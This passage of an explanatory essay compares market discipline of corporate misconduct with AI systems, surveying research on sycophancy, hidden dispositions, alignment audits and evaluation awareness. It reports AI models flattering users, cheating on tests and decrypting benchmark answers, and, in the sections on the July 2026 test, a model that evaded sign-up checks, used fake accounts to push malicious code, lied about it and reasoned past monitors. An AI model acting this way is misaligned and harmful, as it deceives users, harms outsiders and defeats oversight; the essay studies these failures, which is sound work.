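Ater and Yoseph suggest that buyers were willing to pay less and may also have suspected that the cars still on offer were the bad ones, as in Akerlof's market for lemons. The fall in sales was concentrated among private sellers. Strittmatter and Lechner (2019) studied advertisements on a used-car website and found that more Volkswagen diesels came up for sale after the scandal, and that asking prices fell for the cars most likely to contain the software. They explain this with a model in which owners who care about pollution sell to buyers who care less.

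If that is right, some customers did punish Volkswagen for harming other people. But the same price fall could reflect anger at the lie, worry that a repair would make the car slower or less fuel-efficient, or the expectation that other buyers would pay less. These motives are hard to separate here because Volkswagen had sold cleanliness as a feature. It advertised "fewer NOx emissions than comparable gasoline engines", and its diesels won Green Car of the Year awards in 2009 and 2010. Someone who paid for a clean car and got a dirty one was cheated as a customer. A carmaker whose cars polluted as much but were never advertised as clean might lose far fewer customers.

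Regulators punished Volkswagen for offences that did not depend on whether any driver minded the pollution. The company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The conspiracy charge covered breaking the Clean Air Act as well as deceiving customers and the government. The obstruction charge concerned thousands of documents that about 40 employees had deleted as the company prepared to confess.

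### The damage to other German carmakers

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that the scandal also hurt BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which might have been expected to gain the customers Volkswagen lost. The researchers estimate that American buyers valued the other German makers' cars at $2,057 less on average, and that those makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower as a result.

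Bachmann and colleagues obtained these figures partly by comparing how different makers' sales changed after the scandal, and partly by modelling how buyers choose between cars. The 34.6% is therefore the gap between actual sales and an estimate of what the makers would have sold without the scandal, not a fall from the previous year. Its accuracy depends on that estimate.

Klein and Leffler had warned that a whole industry suffers when buyers cannot tell which firm cheated. Here buyers knew that Volkswagen had cheated, but they still became warier of other German cars. Their caution was reasonable, because they could not check BMW's exhaust any more than Volkswagen's, and firms with similar technology might have taken similar shortcuts.

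Such spillovers could give firms a reason to watch each other. But a firm that discovers a rival's cheating may keep quiet, as the asbestos makers did, if exposure would frighten its own customers.

### Why investors reacted less to General Motors

Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior*, compare Volkswagen with General Motors, which had sold cars with faulty ignition switches. General Motors executives had known for more than a decade about the switches, which were linked to 124 deaths. When the US government sued in April 2014, General Motors shares fell by only 1.8% in a week. Volkswagen shares fell by 50% in the week after the EPA's announcement, according to a news report that the paper cites. Other estimates of Volkswagen's fall are lower, but still far above 1.8%.

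This seems to contradict the evidence that investors react more when a firm harms its customers than when it harms third parties. General Motors had endangered the people in its cars, while most of Volkswagen's victims had never dealt with the company. But Volkswagen had also deceived its buyers, and investors could foresee enormous legal costs, so its share price does not measure how much customers cared about the children who breathed the exhaust.

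Carberry and colleagues studied 345 cases of misconduct in five European countries from 1995 to 2005, and argue that news coverage explains much of the variation in how investors reacted. Share prices fell more when the first reports gave clear and credible information that misconduct had occurred, that the company was responsible, and that the problem extended beyond a few individuals. Volkswagen fits this pattern well, because a government agency announced that the company had put illegal software in about half a million cars, which nobody could mistake for an accident. A faulty switch, by contrast, looks like an ordinary engineering mistake until someone proves that managers knew about it.

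The two share-price falls are not a clean test of this explanation. General Motors had begun recalling its cars two months before the April lawsuit, so investors may already have reacted to much of the news. The count of 124 deaths also dates from 2015, and investors in April 2014 knew of far fewer.

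## AI flattery: a trait users experience and reward

People who use AI models often encounter sycophancy directly, whereas Volkswagen drivers could not see the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust. The tenant who hoped to withhold her rent could read every word of the answer that favoured her, but she could not tell whether a less agreeable answer would have served her better. If she mistakes agreement for good advice, as smokers mistook the mildness of filtered cigarettes for safety, she will return for more of it. Customer choice would then reward sycophancy, which is worse than failing to punish it.

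That argument holds only if users prefer flattering answers and those answers leave them or somebody else worse off. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give stronger evidence that users like agreement than that agreement harms them.

### How training on ratings strengthens agreement

Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the AI model to score well on it. Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers were.

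*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a strong tendency. Suppose the tenant's question rests on a mistake about the law. Before this stage of training, the model agrees with the mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5ᵝ, where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

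| β | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training on ratings) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

The raters only leaned towards agreement, but the model ends up agreeing three times out of four. The same process reduces flattery if raters lean towards corrections, and it can't increase flattery if the model never agreed with the mistake to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Although the correcting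 answers scored higher on most questions, a model that had gone through the full training still agreed with mistakes more often than it had before.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that training produces more flattery when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to approve of an answer that confirms it. Users rate answers to their own questions when they press a thumbs-up button.

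Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a romantic partner word for word. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one in a thousand. But in separate data on user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying, for example, "it wasn't me". A rating given earlier in the conversation cannot reflect that regret. These categories are broader than sycophancy, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users, so the data support the conjecture that users reward flattery only loosely.

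### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. People responding to general requests for advice endorsed the action 39% of the time. The article gives the models' rate as 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts about personal conflicts, although Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post.

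Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model whose replies either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

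| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Some of the harm therefore falls on a friend or partner who gets no apology and may never have used the AI model. Many participants nevertheless called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest".

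These are large effects for a single conversation, but they measure the difference between an approving adviser and a disapproving one. The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody knows how many of the 800 people who discussed their own conflicts had been in the wrong, so some may have been right not to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found a weaker result when they compared a sycophantic model with a neutral version whose replies had the approving language removed. In their experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one.

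### Whether people would be better off without the advice

A flattering adviser may still be more useful than no adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first discussed the choice with an AI model for about three minutes.

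The model was plainly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported whatever the participant was already inclined to do. Yet the conversations brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, participants also became slightly more accurate. If people had taken the model's considerations at face value, the two groups should have moved further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that they would.

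Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, allow for it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than others did, which fits this explanation.

But users could not fully allow for the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the model to help people feel confident in their leaning, supporting considerations rose to 77% of the total and the narrowing almost disappeared. On this measure, the extra flattery left people about where they would have been with no conversation. They lost the help that a franker model would have given them, and would not notice the loss because they never received that advice.

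The decisions were short and mostly impersonal, and few concerned whether the participant had treated somebody badly. This may explain much of the difference from Cheng's results. People can probably discount flattery about an investment more easily than flattery about their own conduct.

Users may also find it hard to discount flattery made up entirely of true statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied people trying to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising sequence", and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". An agreeable assistant offers 10, 12, 14, which fits both the guess and the rule, so the person grows more confident without getting closer to the answer. A random example such as 3, 8, 21 would have exposed the mistake. When participants used an ordinary GPT model that had not been told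 to flatter them, their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds.

### How much flattery users want

In one study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without being told which was which. When asked which model they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

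Some people seem to prefer a flattering chatbot even when they feel they are learning less from it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies, but those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

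This appetite seems to have a limit, however. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

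About 200 people then each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version, compared with 4.41 with the default, and they found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. In a separate task, the version people used made no detectable difference to the quality of the emails they wrote.

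Participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement, and the experiment could not separate the two. If tone was the problem, a frank model might become popular if its developer made it more tactful.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found no demand for extra flattery. Participants rated the more sycophantic model slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. That drop was only marginally significant, and it was very small given that the added sycophancy removed nearly all of the model's effect on their decisions.

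These results suggest that customers push models towards a comfortable level of flattery and keep them there, because they approve less of a much franker model but no more of a more flattering one. The models on sale are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and there had been no significant trend since 2024.

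### Whether it helps to notice

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. This is encouraging, but a questionnaire about flattery prompts people to look for it, and the chatbots differed greatly from each other.

Noticing flattery does not seem to remove its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic model about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced their moral trust in the model by 0.18 standard deviations and their wish to use it again by 0.15. It had no reliable effect on how right they thought they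 were or on their willingness to make amends. The experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so labels may help a little.

A label like this could drive away some of a developer's customers without protecting the ones who stay. The customers who leave would still pressure the developer to change the model, but a developer that expects to lose them has little reason to display the label.

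Some users who recognise AI flattery do not want less of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. In about 9% of them, users expressed serious concern, for instance that the model validated harmful thoughts, or that its praise had become meaningless because it praised everything. Others welcomed the validation and compared it to a technique therapists use.

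### Who might push the other way

The strongest evidence that criticism works comes from an extreme case in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them outrageously. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that describes this withdrawal and a training signal aimed at sycophancy, so the people who train models did learn of the problem.

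Four months later, users made the opposite complaint. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better at software engineering and less prone to false statements, but many users missed the rapport they had built up with GPT-4o. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and in October it announced a version with more of the personality people had liked. These users were attached to more than flattery, and OpenAI did not restore the withdrawn update, but the episode shows that public pressure can also favour the more agreeable model.

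Experience with AI may offer some protection, since weekly AI users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment benefited more from the advice. It may protect people less in quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of flattery persisted after they controlled for familiarity with AI.

Business buyers should be harder to flatter. A firm that uses an AI model to review contracts can have its lawyers check a sample, and will not want a model that approves a bad clause because an employee seemed to like it. The firm can also tell the model to be frank. Naveed and Fain's instruction to be objective raised accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%, and Lee mentions a simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 74%. None of these experiments observed businesses choosing between models, so the argument rests on businesses' incentives, which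 vary. A company that sells a companionship app earns money when users enjoy the conversation and return, so it could well choose the model that flatters them.

### Effects that only large comparisons reveal

Some flattery is visible only to someone who can compare different users' conversations. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing one conflict from opposing sides. The default model told both sides that they were not to blame in 25% of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. In such cases, two flatmates asking about the same argument would both be reassured, and neither could discover the problem from their own conversation.

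Slow effects on people's lives are harder still to detect. As part of their research on close relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI model, or to none. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Compared with the neutral group, they were also more inclined to take personal problems to the AI model relative to friends and family. No participant could have noticed the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, because nobody knew how satisfied they would have been with the other model.

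The trial also found that, compared with the neutral model, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them or how humble they were about their own opinions. Emotional well-being did not differ between the three AI groups either, which agrees with some other trials of similar length.

This offers little comfort yet. With about 340 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.21 standard deviations. The two effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found were 0.20 and 0.19, so the trial was barely large enough to detect them and could easily have missed others of the same size. The satisfaction result also came from an exploratory measure, which makes it more likely to be a fluke.

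Three weeks is also too short to show whether flattering advice ends marriages or leads people to lose their jobs, and none of these experiments measured such outcomes. If flattering advice raised the share of couples who separate in a year from 5% to 5.5%, researchers would need about 31,000 couples in each group to detect the change, according to the formula used for Vioxx. A large AI company has more than enough users for such a trial, but it may see as little commercial need for one as Merck's executives saw for a heart trial.

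## AI dispositions that ordinary use does not reveal

Flattery appears in millions of ordinary conversations, even if its effects on people's lives are hard to detect. Other dispositions rarely appear in ordinary use, so users don't see anything to complain about.

Some dispositions show only in rare circumstances. An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) may follow the rules for months and break them only when it cannot finish a task any other way. Other dispositions show only when the model judges that it is unobserved, much as Volkswagen's cars exceeded emissions limits only when they were not being tested. A disposition can also lie in a model's reasons for acting. One agent may leave a company's payroll files alone because it has no legitimate reason to open them, and another because it has not found the password. The two behave identically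 until they come across the password, for example in an email.

A satisfied user learns almost nothing about such dispositions. Suppose a fault spoils one conversation in 100,000 and doesn't affect the rest. An office manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her company's model has this fault, and her staff then have 10,000 satisfactory conversations with it. A model without the fault would always produce such a run, and a faulty one would do so about 90.5% of the time (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The chance that the model is faulty is therefore still 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 1), or about 47.5%.

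Misconduct by an AI agent may even make users happier. A manager who sees only finished work will prefer the agent that finishes more, even if it does so by breaking rules she never thought to check.

### What an auditor can find through a chat window

Alignment audits, which systematically search a model for unwanted goals or tendencies, come closest to measuring hidden dispositions. But when an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether the model has no such disposition or the audit missed it. Researchers therefore plant a disposition in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

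In a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring of its work, and trained it to conceal that goal. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

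In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and tested 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, a method inspired by the 2025 study, and half from sample conversations. They then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others were narrow, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers.

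The investigator, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates with ordinary chat and with some of the additional tools.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of standard automated test conversations | 30.9% |
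| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that supply the opening words of its answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to its internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Chat alone, which is roughly what a buyer has, exposed about a third of the planted behaviours. The most successful method removes the usual division into user and assistant, which is possible for someone running a downloaded open model but not for a customer typing into a chat window.

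Trying again with the same method might not help much, because the investigator failed mostly on particular behaviours. With chat alone, it reliably identified the models that flattered users, and in 60 of 64 runs it identified models that withheld information to protect animals. It found deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64 runs. It rarely found favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, because the models behave normally with an investigator that never claims to work at Anthropic. When the investigator made these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users from Anthropic. At least in the models with weaker training against confession, it then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

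The hardest models had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing it. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training.

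A buyer would probably do worse than the 35.5%, since the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The planted behaviours may also leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that arises gradually in ordinary training. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available, and few models with real faults will have been trained to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could only send prompts and read answers failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

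### When a model recognises a test

Audits and tests measure a disposition only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks it believes are real work and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 17.5%. If the next version recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 7.5%, and the model will seem much improved even though it cheats just as often in real work.

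Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on test results, with each major model. For recent cards, it used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the share of audit conversations with a strong sign of this.

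| Model | Share of audit conversations |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct the other results for this effect.

Varying what a model is told can show whether it behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that contained a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable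 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the post calls it very tentative, but some of the post's other results fit the same pattern. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Those results alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but Fable 5.2 also exploited accidental loopholes in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

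A model that recognises a test can also make its results meaningless by obtaining the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, developed some that the models it tested could not reliably tell from real use. But each new model may be better at spotting the difference. AISI later tested two newer Claude models, and although neither spontaneously sabotaged safety research, it could not rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised a test.

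### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, AISI set seven models a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

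XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the simulated network got software from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and chose a project there that was unrelated to the test. It evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 claimed it was an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to put it back. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

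The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI discovered the behaviour when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, up to three days after the misconduct began. It did not find it by checking how well the agents did the task. If the attack had worked and led the agent to the protected data, a customer who checked only the result would have seen a solved challenge. The maintainer was not a customer, so had no business to withdraw.

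The conditions were unusual, because ordinary customers cannot get Mythos 5 without its safeguards and because AISI had worded the task wrongly in some runs, so that the agent could not solve it within the rules. The wording error does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

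Anthropic had partly noticed the tendency before the June release. It judged from its tests that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity suggested it represented these actions as wrong. A careful buyer could have read that warning without learning what Mythos 5 might do to a stranger's software project.

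### Replaying the decision

AISI could approximately rerun the Mythos 5 incident under different conditions, whereas a doctor cannot go back and give a Vioxx patient a different pill before her heart attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, changed what it knew, and let it continue. Another AI program simulated the internet's replies, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

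An agent on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far, so the researchers could change the information the model had by editing that summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times with each number of additions they tried. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

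With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was against the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

A buyer who wondered whether a model would do such a thing would naturally ask it, but these replays show that the answer can be misleading. Six of the seven models compared, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

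The researchers also used the replays to study the model's reasons. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that he was simulated, and supported this with bad arguments. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training.

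Reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor, a program that watches an agent's work for signs of trouble. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have raised no alarm, because the model described the attack in its reasoning as part of an exercise. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. Most customers have less evidence than a monitor does, since they see at most a summary of the reasoning.

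### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated challenges to test whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not try, the main reason found in its private reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
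| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, apparently for different reasons. A model that holds back mainly because it cannot open an email account may attack once it can, or its more capable successor may. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. These reasons come from the models' own reasoning, which may not be accurate, but the difference is not visible from the record of attacks alone.

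Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the test in 45% of cases. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped. AISI says it cannot confidently credit training, since the newer models might have behaved well only because they recognised the test.

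The size of the improvement is less certain in other tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a separate assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for the earlier Mythos. The rate fell sharply in both assessments, though they measured different things, and a remaining rate of 30% would worry a buyer much more than one of 0.3%.

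Awareness can also distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that believes the whole environment is fake may attack on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. This is a weak defence, though, because a model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one. In July, Mythos 5 was attacking a real person when it decided that he was simulated.

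Even a perfect score leaves some risk. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, but a model that delivers it on average once in every 200 such tasks would have about a 22% chance of the same result.

### The same fault in every copy

The replays worked because AISI could run the same model repeatedly. Copies of a model share their dispositions, so AISI's findings apply to every copy of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version explains that Fable 5, the version on general sale, is the same model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards. What testers learn about either is therefore evidence about both, though the safeguards may stop Fable from acting on a tendency it shares with Mythos.

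Identical copies of an AI do not always behave the same way. Mythos 5 broke out of the intended task in nine of 43 runs, so someone who watched only a few runs could easily have seen nothing wrong. Testers can address this by doing more runs, which costs far less than adding patients to a drug trial.

Copies of a model share its dispositions. If a widely used model has a bad disposition, every firm that depends on it can be exposed at the same time when circumstances trigger it. Copies can also build on each other's misconduct. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

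Switching suppliers may not protect customers. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of attack in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they cite real incidents involving models from Meta and Google. This resembles the markets in which all four AI sellers were copies of one model, except that here the models come from competing companies.

### Models that last a few months

Insulation workers used asbestos for decades before anyone counted the deaths, and Vioxx was on sale for five years. AI models change much faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models before release, published its summaries for Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (METR 2026). Mythos 5 was the latest version for 84 days. AISI discovered the July incident after seven weeks and published its full analysis 87 days later, by which time Anthropic had replaced the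 model.

Rapid replacement limits the harm one version can do, provided the next version does not have the same fault. A company can also swap the model behind its service in a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its most flattering update, whereas asbestos is still in buildings half a century later.

But slow harm becomes harder to trace. At this pace, a one-year study of whether a model's advice leads couples to separate would outlast four versions. When the results came out, the company could reply that it no longer sold that model, and researchers would have to start again with the new one. Users who had consulted several versions might not know which one gave the advice. The company keeps its name for longer than its models, so its reputation can still suffer, but only if people believe its current models resemble the old ones.

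Replacing a model also makes its good test results less useful. A buyer who relied on an audit of Mythos 5.1 would have needed a new audit after 69 days.

### Faults the maker does not know about

Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did because they had written it, but an AI developer can be unaware of what its own models have done. In July 2026, Anthropic announced three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR to review. Those records contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, from seven months earlier, in January.

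Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further incident of similar severity. Johns-Manville had no comparable records and could not have looked up every worker who had breathed its asbestos dust. Anthropic's records make AI misconduct much easier to trace afterwards, at least for the company that holds them, but outsiders cannot run such a search. A review in which one Claude model judges another may also miss behaviour that both tend to treat as acceptable.

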